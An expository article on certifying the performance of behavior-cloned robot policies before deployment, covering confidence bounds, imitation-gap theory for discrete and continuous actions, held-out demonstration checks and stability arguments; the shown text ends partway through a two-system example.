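# Bounding the performance of imitation-learned policies before deployment

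## What a cloned policy is and what a bound on it says

Behavior cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying recorded examples. A person steers a robot arm through the task dozens or hundreds of times while a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings and the person's command at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a function that predicts the command from the readings. Engineers applied the idea to self-driving vehicles in the late 1980s, and today it underlies much of robot manipulation. The method is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to write a formula for good behavior or build a simulator. However, it also doesn't produce a description of what the resulting function will do, so anyone who wants to put the robot to work needs another way to find out how well it will perform. One option is a performance bound, which is a limit such as "at least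 60% of attempts will succeed", together with an argument for trusting it.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The arm's policy is the rule that turns its current observation into its next action, or into probabilities over possible actions. The expert is whoever supplied the demonstrations, here a person at the controls, though it can also be a computer program. The expert need not be skilled at the task. A demonstration is one recorded run by the expert, stored as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the expert took. Training on these pairs produces a cloned policy, or "the clone" for short.

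A rollout is one run of a policy, from the arm's resting position to the end of the task, and the horizon, H, is the number of decisions in it. An arm that makes ten decisions a second and takes thirty seconds to pour has a horizon of 300. A score is a number assigned to each rollout. The simplest score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected score is the success rate.

### Why the training loss is not a performance figure

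Training works by reducing a loss, a measure of how far the clone's predicted actions lie from the expert's. It is tempting to read a low loss as a sign of a good robot. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give definitions that make the trouble easy to see. Write π* for the expert's policy, π for the clone's, and xₕ for the state at step h, meaning the situation of arm, cup and ice at that moment. If the robot picks from a finite list of actions and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the simplest loss and the expected score are:

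Loss(π) = (1/H) · Σₕ P^π* [ π(xₕ) ≠ π*(xₕ) ]

J(π) = E^π [ Σₕ rₕ ]

Here rₕ is the part of the score earned at step h. The superscripts matter most. In the loss, the probability runs over states that come up when the expert is driving. In the expected score, the clone is driving. (The loss a programmer sees on screen is an estimate of the first quantity from a finite set of demonstrations, and a flattering one, since the clone has already fitted those very demonstrations.)

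Suppose the clone lowers the gripper five millimeters to the left of where the expert would have. The next camera image then differs slightly from every image in the demonstrations, so the clone's next prediction is a little worse, and the arm drifts further from what the expert demonstrated. This is called compounding error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore distinguishes the error on the expert's own data from the execution error, which is the extra cost the clone incurs when it acts by itself. How far the execution error can exceed the error on expert data has to be proved, and the answer depends heavily on whether actions are discrete or continuous.

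Even without any drift, an average over steps hides which steps went wrong. A clone that errs on 1% of steps makes about three mistakes in a 300-step pour. Three odd commands while the arm carries the cup across the table may do no harm, but one as the fingers close on the cup can end the run. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters across 27 saved models. The ordinary error on demonstrations held back from training had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success in simulation, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. Counting error only in short decisive stretches such as the grasp, and aligning the predictions with the way the robot would execute them, strengthened the correlation to −0.87. The ordinary error is therefore informative but not dependable. When models differed only in the amount of training data, it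 ranked them almost exactly backwards.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) is the most thorough comparison on a real arm. It compares the losses of four kinds of cloned policy with their success in 930 rollouts of a task in which the arm picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. Loss on the training demonstrations was misleading for comparing amounts of data. Models trained on only 12 demonstrations matched them almost perfectly but performed worst. One kind of policy succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100, although its training loss rose. Error on held-back demonstrations was a better guide to the effect of more data, since for every kind of policy it fell as the data grew and success rose. But ranking the different policies by this error nearly reversed their order of success, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded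 in 3 of 110 rollouts.

The reason is that in 96% of its rollouts, that policy never moved the arm from its resting position. No demonstration can contain this failure, because the person at the controls always moved eventually, and holding still was correct until then. Part of the reversed ranking is an artifact, since Cowling had to score different policies over different numbers of future steps. But two policies scored over the same number of steps had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and still succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts. Almost all of that difference came from how often the arm started moving. These results come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations, so the specific numbers probably don't generalize well, but any test set made only of demonstrations would miss the same kind of failure.

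Even perfect correlations would not make the loss a performance figure. A correlation ranks policies, but it does not turn an error of 5 units into a success rate, let alone a guaranteed one. Establishing a success rate requires either further assumptions that link the loss to the score or another kind of evidence.

### Confidence, tightness and vacuous bounds

Let p be the ice-pouring clone's true success rate, the share of successes it would have over endlessly many rollouts. Nobody can observe p. A tester can, however, watch a limited number of rollouts and compute from them a number B such that, whatever p happens to be,

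P(B ≤ p) ≥ 1 − α.

B is then a lower confidence bound with confidence level 1 − α, which is 95% when α = 0.05. The probability applies to the procedure, since any single B, once computed, is either right or wrong. If the tester repeated the whole series of rollouts many times at the 95% level and computed a new B each time, at most about one B in twenty would be above p.

A bound can hold with high confidence and still say little about a policy's performance. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, point out that the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true mean performance but offers little insight. Bounds that are true but uninformative are called vacuous. A bound with a stated confidence level of 95% can be just as uninformative. For example, a tester could roll a twenty-sided die without ever switching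 the robot on, and report a success rate of "at least 100%" on a 20 and "at least 0%" otherwise. Because this procedure is wrong at most one time in twenty, it gives a valid 95% confidence bound on any robot's success rate.

Suppose the tester runs the clone only once, and reports "at least 5%" if it succeeds and "at least 0%" if it fails. This procedure is also valid at 95%, because the report can be false only if the policy's success rate is below 5%, and such a policy succeeds in a single run less than one time in twenty. But neither report helps someone decide whether to let the robot work in a kitchen.

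The bounds from the die and the single run lack tightness, the tendency of a bound to lie close to the value it limits. Vincent and colleagues measure tightness by the expected shortage, which is the distance by which B falls below p (or zero if B does not fall below p), averaged over the data the tester might have seen. If the clone's true success rate is 80%, the single-run bound has an expected shortage of 76 percentage points. Lowering the confidence from 95% to 80% lets the tester report "at least 20%" after a success, but this only reduces the expected shortage to 64 points. Running more rollouts helps far more. For a given method, any two of confidence, tightness and the number of rollouts determine the third. Because the expected shortage depends on the unknown p, Vincent and colleagues report its largest value over all possible p, which a tester can calculate before the first rollout.

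Bounds proved from the training loss can also be vacuous. For example, a bound of 150 percentage points on how far the clone's success rate can fall below the expert's is correct but uninformative, because two success rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

### Four choices that make a claim precise

We can't bound how well a robot pours ice until we define what counts as pouring. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that emptied its ice into the sink, held the cup unsteadily above the table for a few seconds, then put it down and knocked it over. Of the three authors who were watching, two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends defining success in advance, in this case as picking up the cup, pouring all the ice into the sink, and putting the cup back without tipping it over. The choice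 of score matters because the same policy can do badly on one and well on another. One of the paper's pancake-flipping policies completed the full task in 4 of 23 runs but flipped the pancake in all 23. A score can also be continuous, such as the weight of ice that ends up on the floor.

A success rate also depends on the population of conditions it covers. Badithela and colleagues describe this population as a probability distribution over environments, which vary in objects, lighting, table texture and starting positions, and define mean performance as the expected score over that distribution. Statistical bounds usually require test runs to be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each run is a fresh draw from the same population and no run influences another. A sunset halfway through testing can break this assumption because the later runs take place under different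 lighting.

A sound bound most easily stops applying when the population changes. A shirt-folding policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganized, it succeeded in 0 of 8 runs from the same four arrangements. Something in the room had changed that no one had listed as a condition. Such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of deployment is called a distribution shift. For much the same reason, Vincent and colleagues tested the ice-pouring arm separately with and without a second red object in view, and got very different results. An average over the population can mislead even without a shift. The shirt policy succeeded in 72% of runs overall, but all its failures came from two of its five starting arrangements.

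A claim can also be relative to the expert or absolute. The imitation gap is the expert's expected score minus the clone's, J(π*) − J(π). It is the natural quantity to bound when demonstrations are the only evidence, because they show what the expert does but not what the task requires. However, a clone with a small gap can still perform poorly if the expert does. If the expert spills the ice one time in five, a clone within 5 percentage points of the expert may succeed only 75% of the time. Calculating an absolute figure from the gap requires a separate estimate of the expert's success rate, and the demonstrations will overstate that rate if someone removed the failed ones before training.

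The last choice is whether to bound the average run or the worst runs. This matters little when each run is scored only as a success or failure, because the probability of failure then determines the whole distribution. For costs that vary, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) sets out the usual options. The expected value is the long-run average. The value-at-risk at level τ is the smallest cost that a share τ of rollouts does not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average cost over the worst 1 − τ share. Suppose that of every 100 pours, 90 spill 2 grams of ice, 8 spill 20 grams and 2 spill 200 grams. The expected spill is 7.4 grams, the value-at-risk at the 95% level is 20 grams, and the conditional value-at-risk at that level is 92 grams. Which one to bound depends on whether the owner is concerned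 about occasional small spills or cannot tolerate a large one.

These choices turn "it works" into a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the clone meets the written criterion in at least 60% of rollouts, for cup positions drawn at random from this part of the counter, under this lighting." A certificate consists of such a statement, its evidence, and the assumptions under which it holds.

### Routes to a bound

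The certificate someone can obtain depends mostly on what data they can collect. Someone with only demonstrations must rely on assumptions about the expert and the dynamics, which are how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions. For discrete actions, Foster and colleagues assume that the set of policies training can choose from includes the expert's. For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues' positive result requires demonstrations with enough spread and an expert whose corrections make disturbances die away.

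In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) address the case where nobody can state the score function. They infer a range of plausible score functions from ranked demonstrations and look for a lower limit on the clone's performance under the demonstrator's true score function. They still have to find out how the clone behaves, which demonstrations by someone else cannot show.

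Test runs and simulation evaluate the clone directly, so neither method requires a good expert. For example, *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) allows for imperfect demonstrations because its guarantee rests on a fresh set of training environments drawn from the same population as deployment. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system to try to prove that it meets a precisely written specification. One central technique explores every possible execution of a discrete model. Falsification only searches for a violation, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the system meets the specification.

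| Route | Evidence needed | Assumption about demonstrations | Assumption about dynamics | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone, discrete actions | Demonstrations and the clone's loss on them | Independent runs of an expert whose policy the trained family can represent | Same in deployment as in the demonstrations | Imitation gap |
| Demonstrations alone, continuous actions | Demonstrations and the clone's loss on them | Smooth expert; enough spread around the usual path | Disturbances fade under the expert's control | Imitation gap |
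| Inferred score | Demonstrations, often ranked, plus an estimate of the clone's own behavior | Choices or rankings reflect the true score, apart from noise of a known form | Clone's behavior measured under deployment dynamics | Expected score under the demonstrator's unknown score function |
| Test runs | i.i.d. rollouts on the real system | None | No model; no change between testing and deployment | Success rate, or the whole distribution of scores |
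| Simulation | Many simulated rollouts, sometimes paired with real ones | None | Simulator matches reality, or paired real runs correct its errors | Expected score, failure probability or cost of the worst runs |
| Model of the system | Mathematical description of robot, surroundings and policy; written specification | None | Model covers everything the real system can do | Whether every run meets the specification |

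## Bounding the imitation gap from demonstrations when actions are discrete

Suppose the ice-pouring arm chose every move from a short list, such as "left", "down" or "close the gripper". At each step, the clone would either pick the expert's action or not. We could then use a short argument to bound the imitation gap from how often the two disagree on the expert's own states, without letting the clone control the arm.

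### From step errors to a limit on the gap

Let the total score of a rollout lie between 0 and R, with R = 1 when the score is success or failure. Suppose the expert and the clone are both deterministic, so the state determines which action each one picks. Now suppose both start from the same state, and the same chance events occur in both runs for as long as their actions match.

The two runs pass through identical states until the clone first picks a different action from the expert. That first disagreement therefore happens in a state the expert reached, the kind that demonstrations contain. The runs' scores are equal if the clone never disagrees and differ by at most R otherwise. If q is the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert run, the gap is at most R · q.

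The probability that at least one of H events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The loss defined in the previous section, written ε from here on, is that sum divided by H, so q is at most H · ε. Altogether:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ R · q ≤ R · H · ε

With R = 1 and H = 200, a step error ε of 0.1% limits the gap to 0.2. If the expert succeeds in 90% of rollouts, the clone must succeed in at least 70%. A step error of 1% gives a limit of 2, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/H, which is 0.5% here.

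Much of the slack comes from replacing q with H · ε. For 200-step runs, a 1% step error gives a q of 1% if the clone is wrong throughout one run in a hundred and perfect in the rest, but a q of 100% if every run contains two isolated disagreements.

Many theoretical papers consider tasks that award up to one point at every step, such as keeping a car on the road. Then R = H, and the limit becomes H² · ε. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives this quadratic growth and links it to compounding error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal version of the argument. The clone makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if it never recovers, it loses the remaining H − t + 1 points. For H = 200 and ε = 0.1%, the expected loss is about 19 points out of 200, compared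 with a limit of 40.

### Why the bound can't shrink in general

No cleverer proof can improve on R · H · ε for every task, because in some tasks the gap really is that large. Foster and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell with an example that has only three states. An example of this kind needs a starting state and two states that the system can never leave, one worth the full score R and the other worth nothing. The expert always moves to the good state. Suppose the clone moves to the bad one in 20% of rollouts, and never errs once it is in the good state. Averaged over 200 steps, its error on the expert's states is only 0.1%, yet it loses the whole score one time in five. The gap is 0.2 · R, exactly the limit. (This clone chooses at random, which the argument above also allows.)

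Ross and Bagnell's example shows how little anyone can conclude from ε alone. It doesn't show that learning is hard, since behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly on it after a single demonstration, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. They found that for tasks with |S| states and rewards of at most 1 per step, the worst-case gap after n demonstrations is at least of order |S| · H²/n, whatever algorithm the learner uses. Behavior cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no other algorithm can improve on its worst-case gap by more than a constant factor in that setting.

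*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains how errors compound. At each step the learner has a chance of about |S|/n of being in a state where no demonstration shows what the expert would do. It has to guess, and after a wrong guess it cannot recover. By step t the chance of having gone wrong is about |S| · t/n, and the learner loses one point for every step it spends off course. Over H steps, the total loss is of order |S| · H²/n. With 100 states and 200 steps, and ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 10 points out of 200 would take about 400,000 demonstrations.

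This lower bound holds even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. DAgger, the best-known algorithm of this kind, runs the current policy, collects the expert's preferred action in every state it visits, and trains on those actions. Such queries help when the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss of score. The recoverability parameter μ measures this as the largest expected score that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The gap is at most μ times the expected number of disagreements in the clone's own rollouts. If a mistake loses at most 2 points out of 200 and the clone disagrees with the expert twice per rollout on average, the gap is at most 4 points. In the three-state example μ is the full score, so queries don't improve the guarantee. More importantly, nobody can count the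 disagreements in the clone's own rollouts from demonstrations alone, because that requires running the clone with the expert available to query.

Knowing the dynamics also helps, because the learner can plan a way back to familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2021 that the worst-case gap then grows as H^1.5 rather than H², and that no algorithm can do better when there are at least three states and the expert may be suboptimal.

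Some tasks have no fixed end. Theorists then multiply the score at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. For γ = 0.99 this effective horizon is 100 steps. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved that the gap is at most

2√2 · r · √D / (1 − γ)²

where r is the largest score at any one step and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the clone's action probabilities lie from the expert's, averaged over the expert's states. They also give a three-state example in which the quadratic dependence on the effective horizon is unavoidable. The formula is very demanding. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points when the best possible total is 100, D would have to be about one eight-millionth. A version in Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, replaces √D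 with a distance that, for deterministic policies, is simply the rate of disagreement. That rate would still have to be 0.05% or less.

### Removing the extra factor of H

The older way of predicting the gap from the number of demonstrations, n, combines two results. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| its size. Learning theory limits the step error to roughly log|Π|/n (with natural logarithms throughout), and the bound derived above multiplies this by R · H. Foster and colleagues showed that the factor of H is often an artifact of counting steps, and that it disappears if we count whole demonstrations that contain a disagreement.

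To see why, take a policy that disagrees with a deterministic expert at one or more steps in a fraction q of expert runs. The chance that it still matches all n training demonstrations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). The chance that at least one policy in Π is this bad and matches them all is at most |Π| · e^(−qn). Setting this bound equal to a small probability δ and solving for q gives log(|Π|/δ)/n. So with confidence 1 − δ, every policy in Π that fits the demonstrations perfectly has a gap of at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/n, which does not contain H.

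A perfect fit is a fragile thing to rely on, though. If the learner minimizes the number of mismatched steps but stops short of the best achievable average by a small amount ε₀, the gap can be as large as R · H · ε₀, and the horizon is back. The main result therefore concerns a different loss, the log loss:

Σ log( 1 / π(aₕ | xₕ) )

The sum runs over all recorded steps, and π(aₕ | xₕ) is the probability that the clone assigns to the action the expert took. Minimizing this sum means finding the policy under which the recorded demonstrations, taken as whole sequences, are most probable. For a deterministic expert, the resulting clone satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

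J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

If training stops short of the minimum log loss, the bound now grows by only a multiple of R · ε₀, where ε₀ is the shortfall in log loss per demonstration. The proof uses the fact that the expert and the clone are equally likely to disagree somewhere in a run whichever of them chooses the actions, because the two runs coincide up to the first disagreement. The proof can therefore move from the expert's states to the clone's without loosening the bound.

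This bound is independent of H only if Π contains the expert's policy and the same parameters are used at every step, as in an ordinary neural network. If each step has separate parameters, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. For example, a lookup table that assigns one of 4 actions to each of 100 states has a log|Π| of about 139, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence and R = 1 takes about 11,400 demonstrations. With a separate table for each of 200 steps, it takes about 2.2 million. The bound therefore doesn't conflict with the H² lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which applies to policies that may behave differently at every step.

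If Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, the gap can again grow with the horizon. When even the best policy in Π has a step error of 0.1%, an algorithm that minimizes mismatches can have a gap of order R · H · 0.1%, however many demonstrations it is trained on. Minimizing log loss avoids this only if some policy in Π is close to the expert in a stricter sense, which compares the probabilities of entire runs.

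### Experts who vary their actions

Human demonstrators rarely do a task the same way twice. An expert who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half would disagree with an exact copy of itself in half of all runs, so counting disagreements no longer measures how well the clone has learned. For such stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound whose main term is proportional to √(σ² · log|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected score. If both sides of the obstacle are equally good, σ² is zero and the bound again shrinks at the faster 1/n rate. If the choices matter a lot, σ is of the same order as R, and halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations.

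The quadratic dependence on the horizon H can also return here. If each step can earn up to one point, keeping the gap below a fixed number of points takes on the order of H² demonstrations, even when all steps share parameters. No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can query the expert.

Rajaraman and colleagues had earlier found a rate close to 1/n for stochastic experts in tasks with a limited number of states, but their result is for the gap averaged over possible training sets. A clone of a stochastic expert can perform better or worse than the expert, and these differences partly cancel in the average. A confidence bound must also account for the training sets that produce a large gap. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues shows that, for some expert, any algorithm has at least a one in eight chance of a gap of order σ/√n.

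The table lists the rates without constants and minor logarithmic factors. L is log|Π|, and L₁ is the largest such logarithm at any single step.

| Score | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | Stochastic expert, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total between 0 and R | R · L / n | H · R · L₁ / n | R · √(L / n) |
| Up to one point per step (R = H) | H · L / n | H² · L₁ / n | H · √(L / n) |

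Foster and colleagues tested the prediction that the imitation gap doesn't depend on the horizon H in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They varied H from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the scores so that the expert always averaged 1. As H increased, the gap hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank in BeamRider. It grew clearly in a task where a language model had to complete sequences of brackets, and slightly in one where a car had to steer around obstacles. Their explanation is that longer versions of these last two tasks require a more complex expert, which makes log|Π| larger. The size of the expert networks' weights, a rough proxy for complexity, did increase with H, and much more for the brackets than for the car.

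The Walker2d and BeamRider results are good evidence for the trend, but the conditions were favorable. The clone had the same network architecture as the expert, so Π contained the expert's policy by construction. The expert was also deterministic, because it always took its most probable or average action. Neither condition is likely to hold when the expert is a person steering a robot arm. In a further Walker2d experiment, the error on held-back demonstrations tracked the clone's score closely over a single training run with log loss. With squared error, some versions of the clone had nearly the same held-back error but quite different scores.

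### Why these rates are not certificates for large networks

If the policy is a modest neural network with ten million parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, Π contains up to 2^160,000,000 policies, and log|Π| is about 1.1 × 10⁸. The bound of 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n is then vacuous until n exceeds about 890 million demonstrations. Recording that many at thirty seconds per pour would take about 840 years without a break. Even without the factor of 8, n would have to exceed 110 million.

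Real networks learn useful behavior from far fewer demonstrations than the number of possible parameter settings would suggest, so that number is a poor measure of how much data they need. Better measures exist for some families of policies. For example, if the policy's preferences are linear in d features, the gap scales with d/n up to logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues leave open which measure is right for an arbitrary family.

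It is also hard to establish that Π contains the expert's policy. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, which considers language models trained on example answers, objects that the guarantee is meaningful only if log|Π| is small and the demonstrator's policy is in Π, and that meeting these conditions requires strong assumptions about the demonstrator's exact behavior. Nobody knows how to verify those assumptions for a human steering a robot arm. The rates are useful for understanding what makes imitation hard and for deciding whether to collect more demonstrations or shorten the task, but they don't predict how well a particular clone will pour ice.

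### Checking whole demonstrations

The inequality gap ≤ R · q is more practical, because a tester can estimate q for a finished clone. The tester sets aside some expert demonstrations before training and freezes the clone afterwards. For each held-out demonstration, the tester feeds the recorded observations to the clone one by one and compares its actions with the expert's. A demonstration counts as clean only if every action matches.

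If the true probability of a disagreement is q, the chance that all m held-out demonstrations are clean is (1 − q)ᵐ. With 95% confidence, a tester who finds no disagreement can therefore conclude that

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For m = 299 this limit is just under 1%, so the gap is at most 1% of R. With 59 demonstrations and no disagreements, the limit is 5%. One disagreement in 299 demonstrations raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, calculated with the exact binomial method that a later section explains for test runs.

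The formula does not include the number of parameters or the horizon, and the result holds whether or not Π contains the expert's policy. It also holds simultaneously for every scoring function with values between 0 and R, including those not yet specified, because identical runs always receive the same score.

But a clean result is very hard to achieve. With a horizon of 200, a clone must make 59,800 correct predictions in a row to match 299 demonstrations. A clone with a step error of 0.1%, scattered independently over the steps, disagrees somewhere in 18% of runs, so no amount of held-out data can bring its limit below 0.18 · R. The check also treats a harmless disagreement, such as closing the gripper a tenth of a second late, as if it lost the entire score. The inequality remains valid for stochastic experts, but even a perfect copy of one would fail many of the comparisons. When actions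 are continuous, two commands almost never match exactly, so a bound has to allow for small differences, which can grow exponentially over the horizon.

The tester must also avoid using the held-out demonstrations to choose among versions of the clone. Someone who checks 20 saved versions on the same 299 demonstrations and keeps a clean one is more likely to get a clean result by luck than someone who checks only one version. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error probability by 20, which raises the limit from 1% to about 2%.

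Collecting 299 demonstrations may take as much effort as running 299 rollouts of the clone, which would measure its success directly. The check therefore makes most sense when running an untested clone is dangerous or when a large archive of demonstrations already exists, as it does for driving.

### What the demonstrations must satisfy

The held-out demonstrations must be independent draws from the conditions of deployment. Steps within a demonstration depend heavily on one another, so the sample size in the example is the 299 demonstrations, not the 59,800 steps. Similarly, fifty demonstrations with the cup in the same position don't count as fifty draws from the whole counter. The clone must also receive the same observations in deployment as in the recordings, and act with the same delay. If the demonstrator's hand was visible to the camera, or if the network takes longer to respond than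 the person did, the clone's run can diverge from the demonstrator's even though every predicted action matched.

Another problem arises when the expert acts on information that the recordings lack. In a standard example, a driver brakes for a hazard that the clone can't see, but the recordings show a dashboard light that is on whenever the driver is already braking. A clone can predict nearly every action correctly by braking when the light is on, but it will never start braking. If each 200-step drive contains one such stop, the step error is 0.5%, but the check on whole demonstrations finds a disagreement in every drive.

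If the expert acts on information the clone lacks, this undermines the rates based on log|Π|, because no policy without that information can reproduce the expert's behavior. The held-out check remains valid as long as the hidden factors have the same distribution in deployment as in the demonstrations and the recordings show the actions the expert chose. But its bound on the imitation gap will often be large, because the clone can't infer what the expert knew.

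Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, derives a bound for this situation. The leading example is a program that learns to set airline ticket prices from past prices. The experts knew about seasonal demand, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also shifted the recorded prices, although the experts didn't know these costs when they set their profit margins. A clone can partly infer the season from the history of prices and sales. But if it simply fits the recorded prices, it also picks up misleading correlations with the costs. Shao's method uses only older history, from at least k steps back, to separate the expert's intentions from these disturbances. With T for the horizon and up to a point per step, the gap is at most

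T² · (c · e · ν + 2d)

Here e is the remaining error of the fit, and ν measures how poorly the older history identifies the expert's policy. The constant c depends on the distribution of the disturbances, and d measures how much of the expert's private information the history does not reveal. The derivation assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the disturbances are added to the expert's actions, and that disturbances k steps apart are independent. If the expert has no private information, the term with d is zero.

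In the ticket-pricing simulation, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, plain behavior cloning scored about as badly as a random policy, and giving the clone access to the history didn't help. Shao's method came closest to the expert, there and in three simulated walking and running tasks with a hidden target speed, but its advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer. The bound would be hard to use as a certificate. With a horizon of 200, the term 2d · T² alone exceeds the maximum score of 200 unless d is 0.25% or less, and d can't be calculated from the demonstrations because it depends on information they don't contain.

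All of these bounds, including the held-out check, are relative to the expert. A tester who knows which held-out demonstrations succeeded can also bound the clone's absolute success rate, by counting the demonstrations in which the expert succeeded and the clone agreed at every step. The clone's success rate is at least the long-run share of such demonstrations, so a lower confidence bound on that share is also one on the clone's success rate. But the share can't exceed the expert's success rate, so a tester can't use this method to certify a good clone from a poor expert's demonstrations.

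## Checking stability when actions are continuous

Commands to a real robot arm are usually real numbers. If the expert shifts the arm 3.172 millimeters to the left and the clone predicts 3.169, that counts as a disagreement. With such commands, the probability q of at least one disagreement in a run is 1, so the bound R · q is vacuous, and more data doesn't help. Simchowitz and colleagues consider an expert whose action is an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, with a slope of at most 1. With n exact samples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case it still has zero chance of matching the expert exactly at a new point.

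Whether small errors stay small depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond to them.

### Whether errors fade or grow

Suppose one number describes how far the gripper is from the expert's path. At each step the system multiplies this deviation by a growth factor a, and the clone adds a constant action error e. If the gripper starts on the path, its deviation after t steps is

dₜ = e · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹) = e · (aᵗ − 1) / (a − 1)

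With a = 0.9, the deviation never reaches 10e, however long the run. With a = 1.1, it reaches about 1,164e after 50 steps. If the action error is 0.01 millimeters, the deviation stays below 0.1 millimeters in the first system and reaches nearly 12 millimeters in the second.

The growth factor depends on how the actions are chosen. A system runs open-loop when its actions are fixed in advance, and closed-loop when a policy picks each action after observing the state. Suppose the system alone multiplies deviations by 1.1 at each step, but the expert also subtracts a fifth of the current deviation. The closed-loop factor is then 0.9, so the system is open-loop unstable but stable under the expert's control, like a broom balanced upright on someone's palm.

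Incremental stability extends the idea to systems with many dimensions. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is (exponentially) incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C · ρᵗ · ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ C · ρᵗ⁻ᵏ · ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where k runs from 1 to t. The effect of a different start, or of a different action at any step, shrinks at least as fast as the powers of ρ. For the closed-loop version, a policy is in control and u and u′ are disturbances added to its actions. The ratio C/(1 − ρ) limits how much the system can magnify a lasting action error. In the scalar example with a = 0.9, C is 1, ρ is 0.9 and the ratio is 10.

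If the clone's own closed loop has this property, a good bound follows. Let E be the clone's average action error on the expert's states, summed over all H steps, and let L be the steepest rate at which the clone's action changes with the state. For tasks worth up to one point per step, with a score that varies no faster than the state and action do, Simchowitz and colleagues show that

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C/(1 − ρ) · (2 + L) · E

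Suppose the clone in the scalar example also subtracts a fifth of the deviation, so L is 0.2 and the multiplier is 22. With an average action error of 0.001 over 200 steps, E is 0.2 and the gap is at most 4.4 points out of 200. However, the demonstrations only show the system under the expert's control, so they don't establish that it is stable under the clone's.

A different argument needs only the expert's loop to be stable. Pfrommer and colleagues published it in 2022 as part of TaSIL (Taylor series imitation learning). If the clone's action differs from the expert's by at most ε · (1 − ρ)/C everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the expert's path, the clone never leaves the tube. The proof is by induction. As long as the clone has stayed in the tube, the combined effect of its action errors is at most ε, so its next state is in the tube too. If C/(1 − ρ) is 10, staying within 10 millimeters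 of the expert requires actions that agree to within 1 millimeter throughout the tube.

Ordinary demonstrations measure the clone's agreement with the expert only along the path at the tube's center. To cover the rest of the tube, TaSIL also trains the clone to match how the expert's action would change if the state changed slightly. This requires information that a person steering a robot arm can't report. In the same year, Tu and colleagues studied restricting training to stable policies, which requires an outside way to tell which policies are stable. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues consider both requirements exceedingly strong in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

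### Why a stable expert is not enough

One might hope that a system that is stable both on its own and under the expert's control would also be stable under a good clone. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it need not be. Their argument uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. In one version, the state has two coordinates, y and z, and the policy picks two actions, u and v. A plus sign marks the next step's value:

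System 1: y⁺ = 1.2y + 0.3z + u, z⁺ = −0.3y + 0.6z + v

System 2: y⁺ = −0.95y + 0.3z + u, z⁺ = 0.6z + v

Expert 1: u = −1.2y − 0.3z, v = 0.3y

Expert 2: u = 0.95y − 0.3z, v = 0

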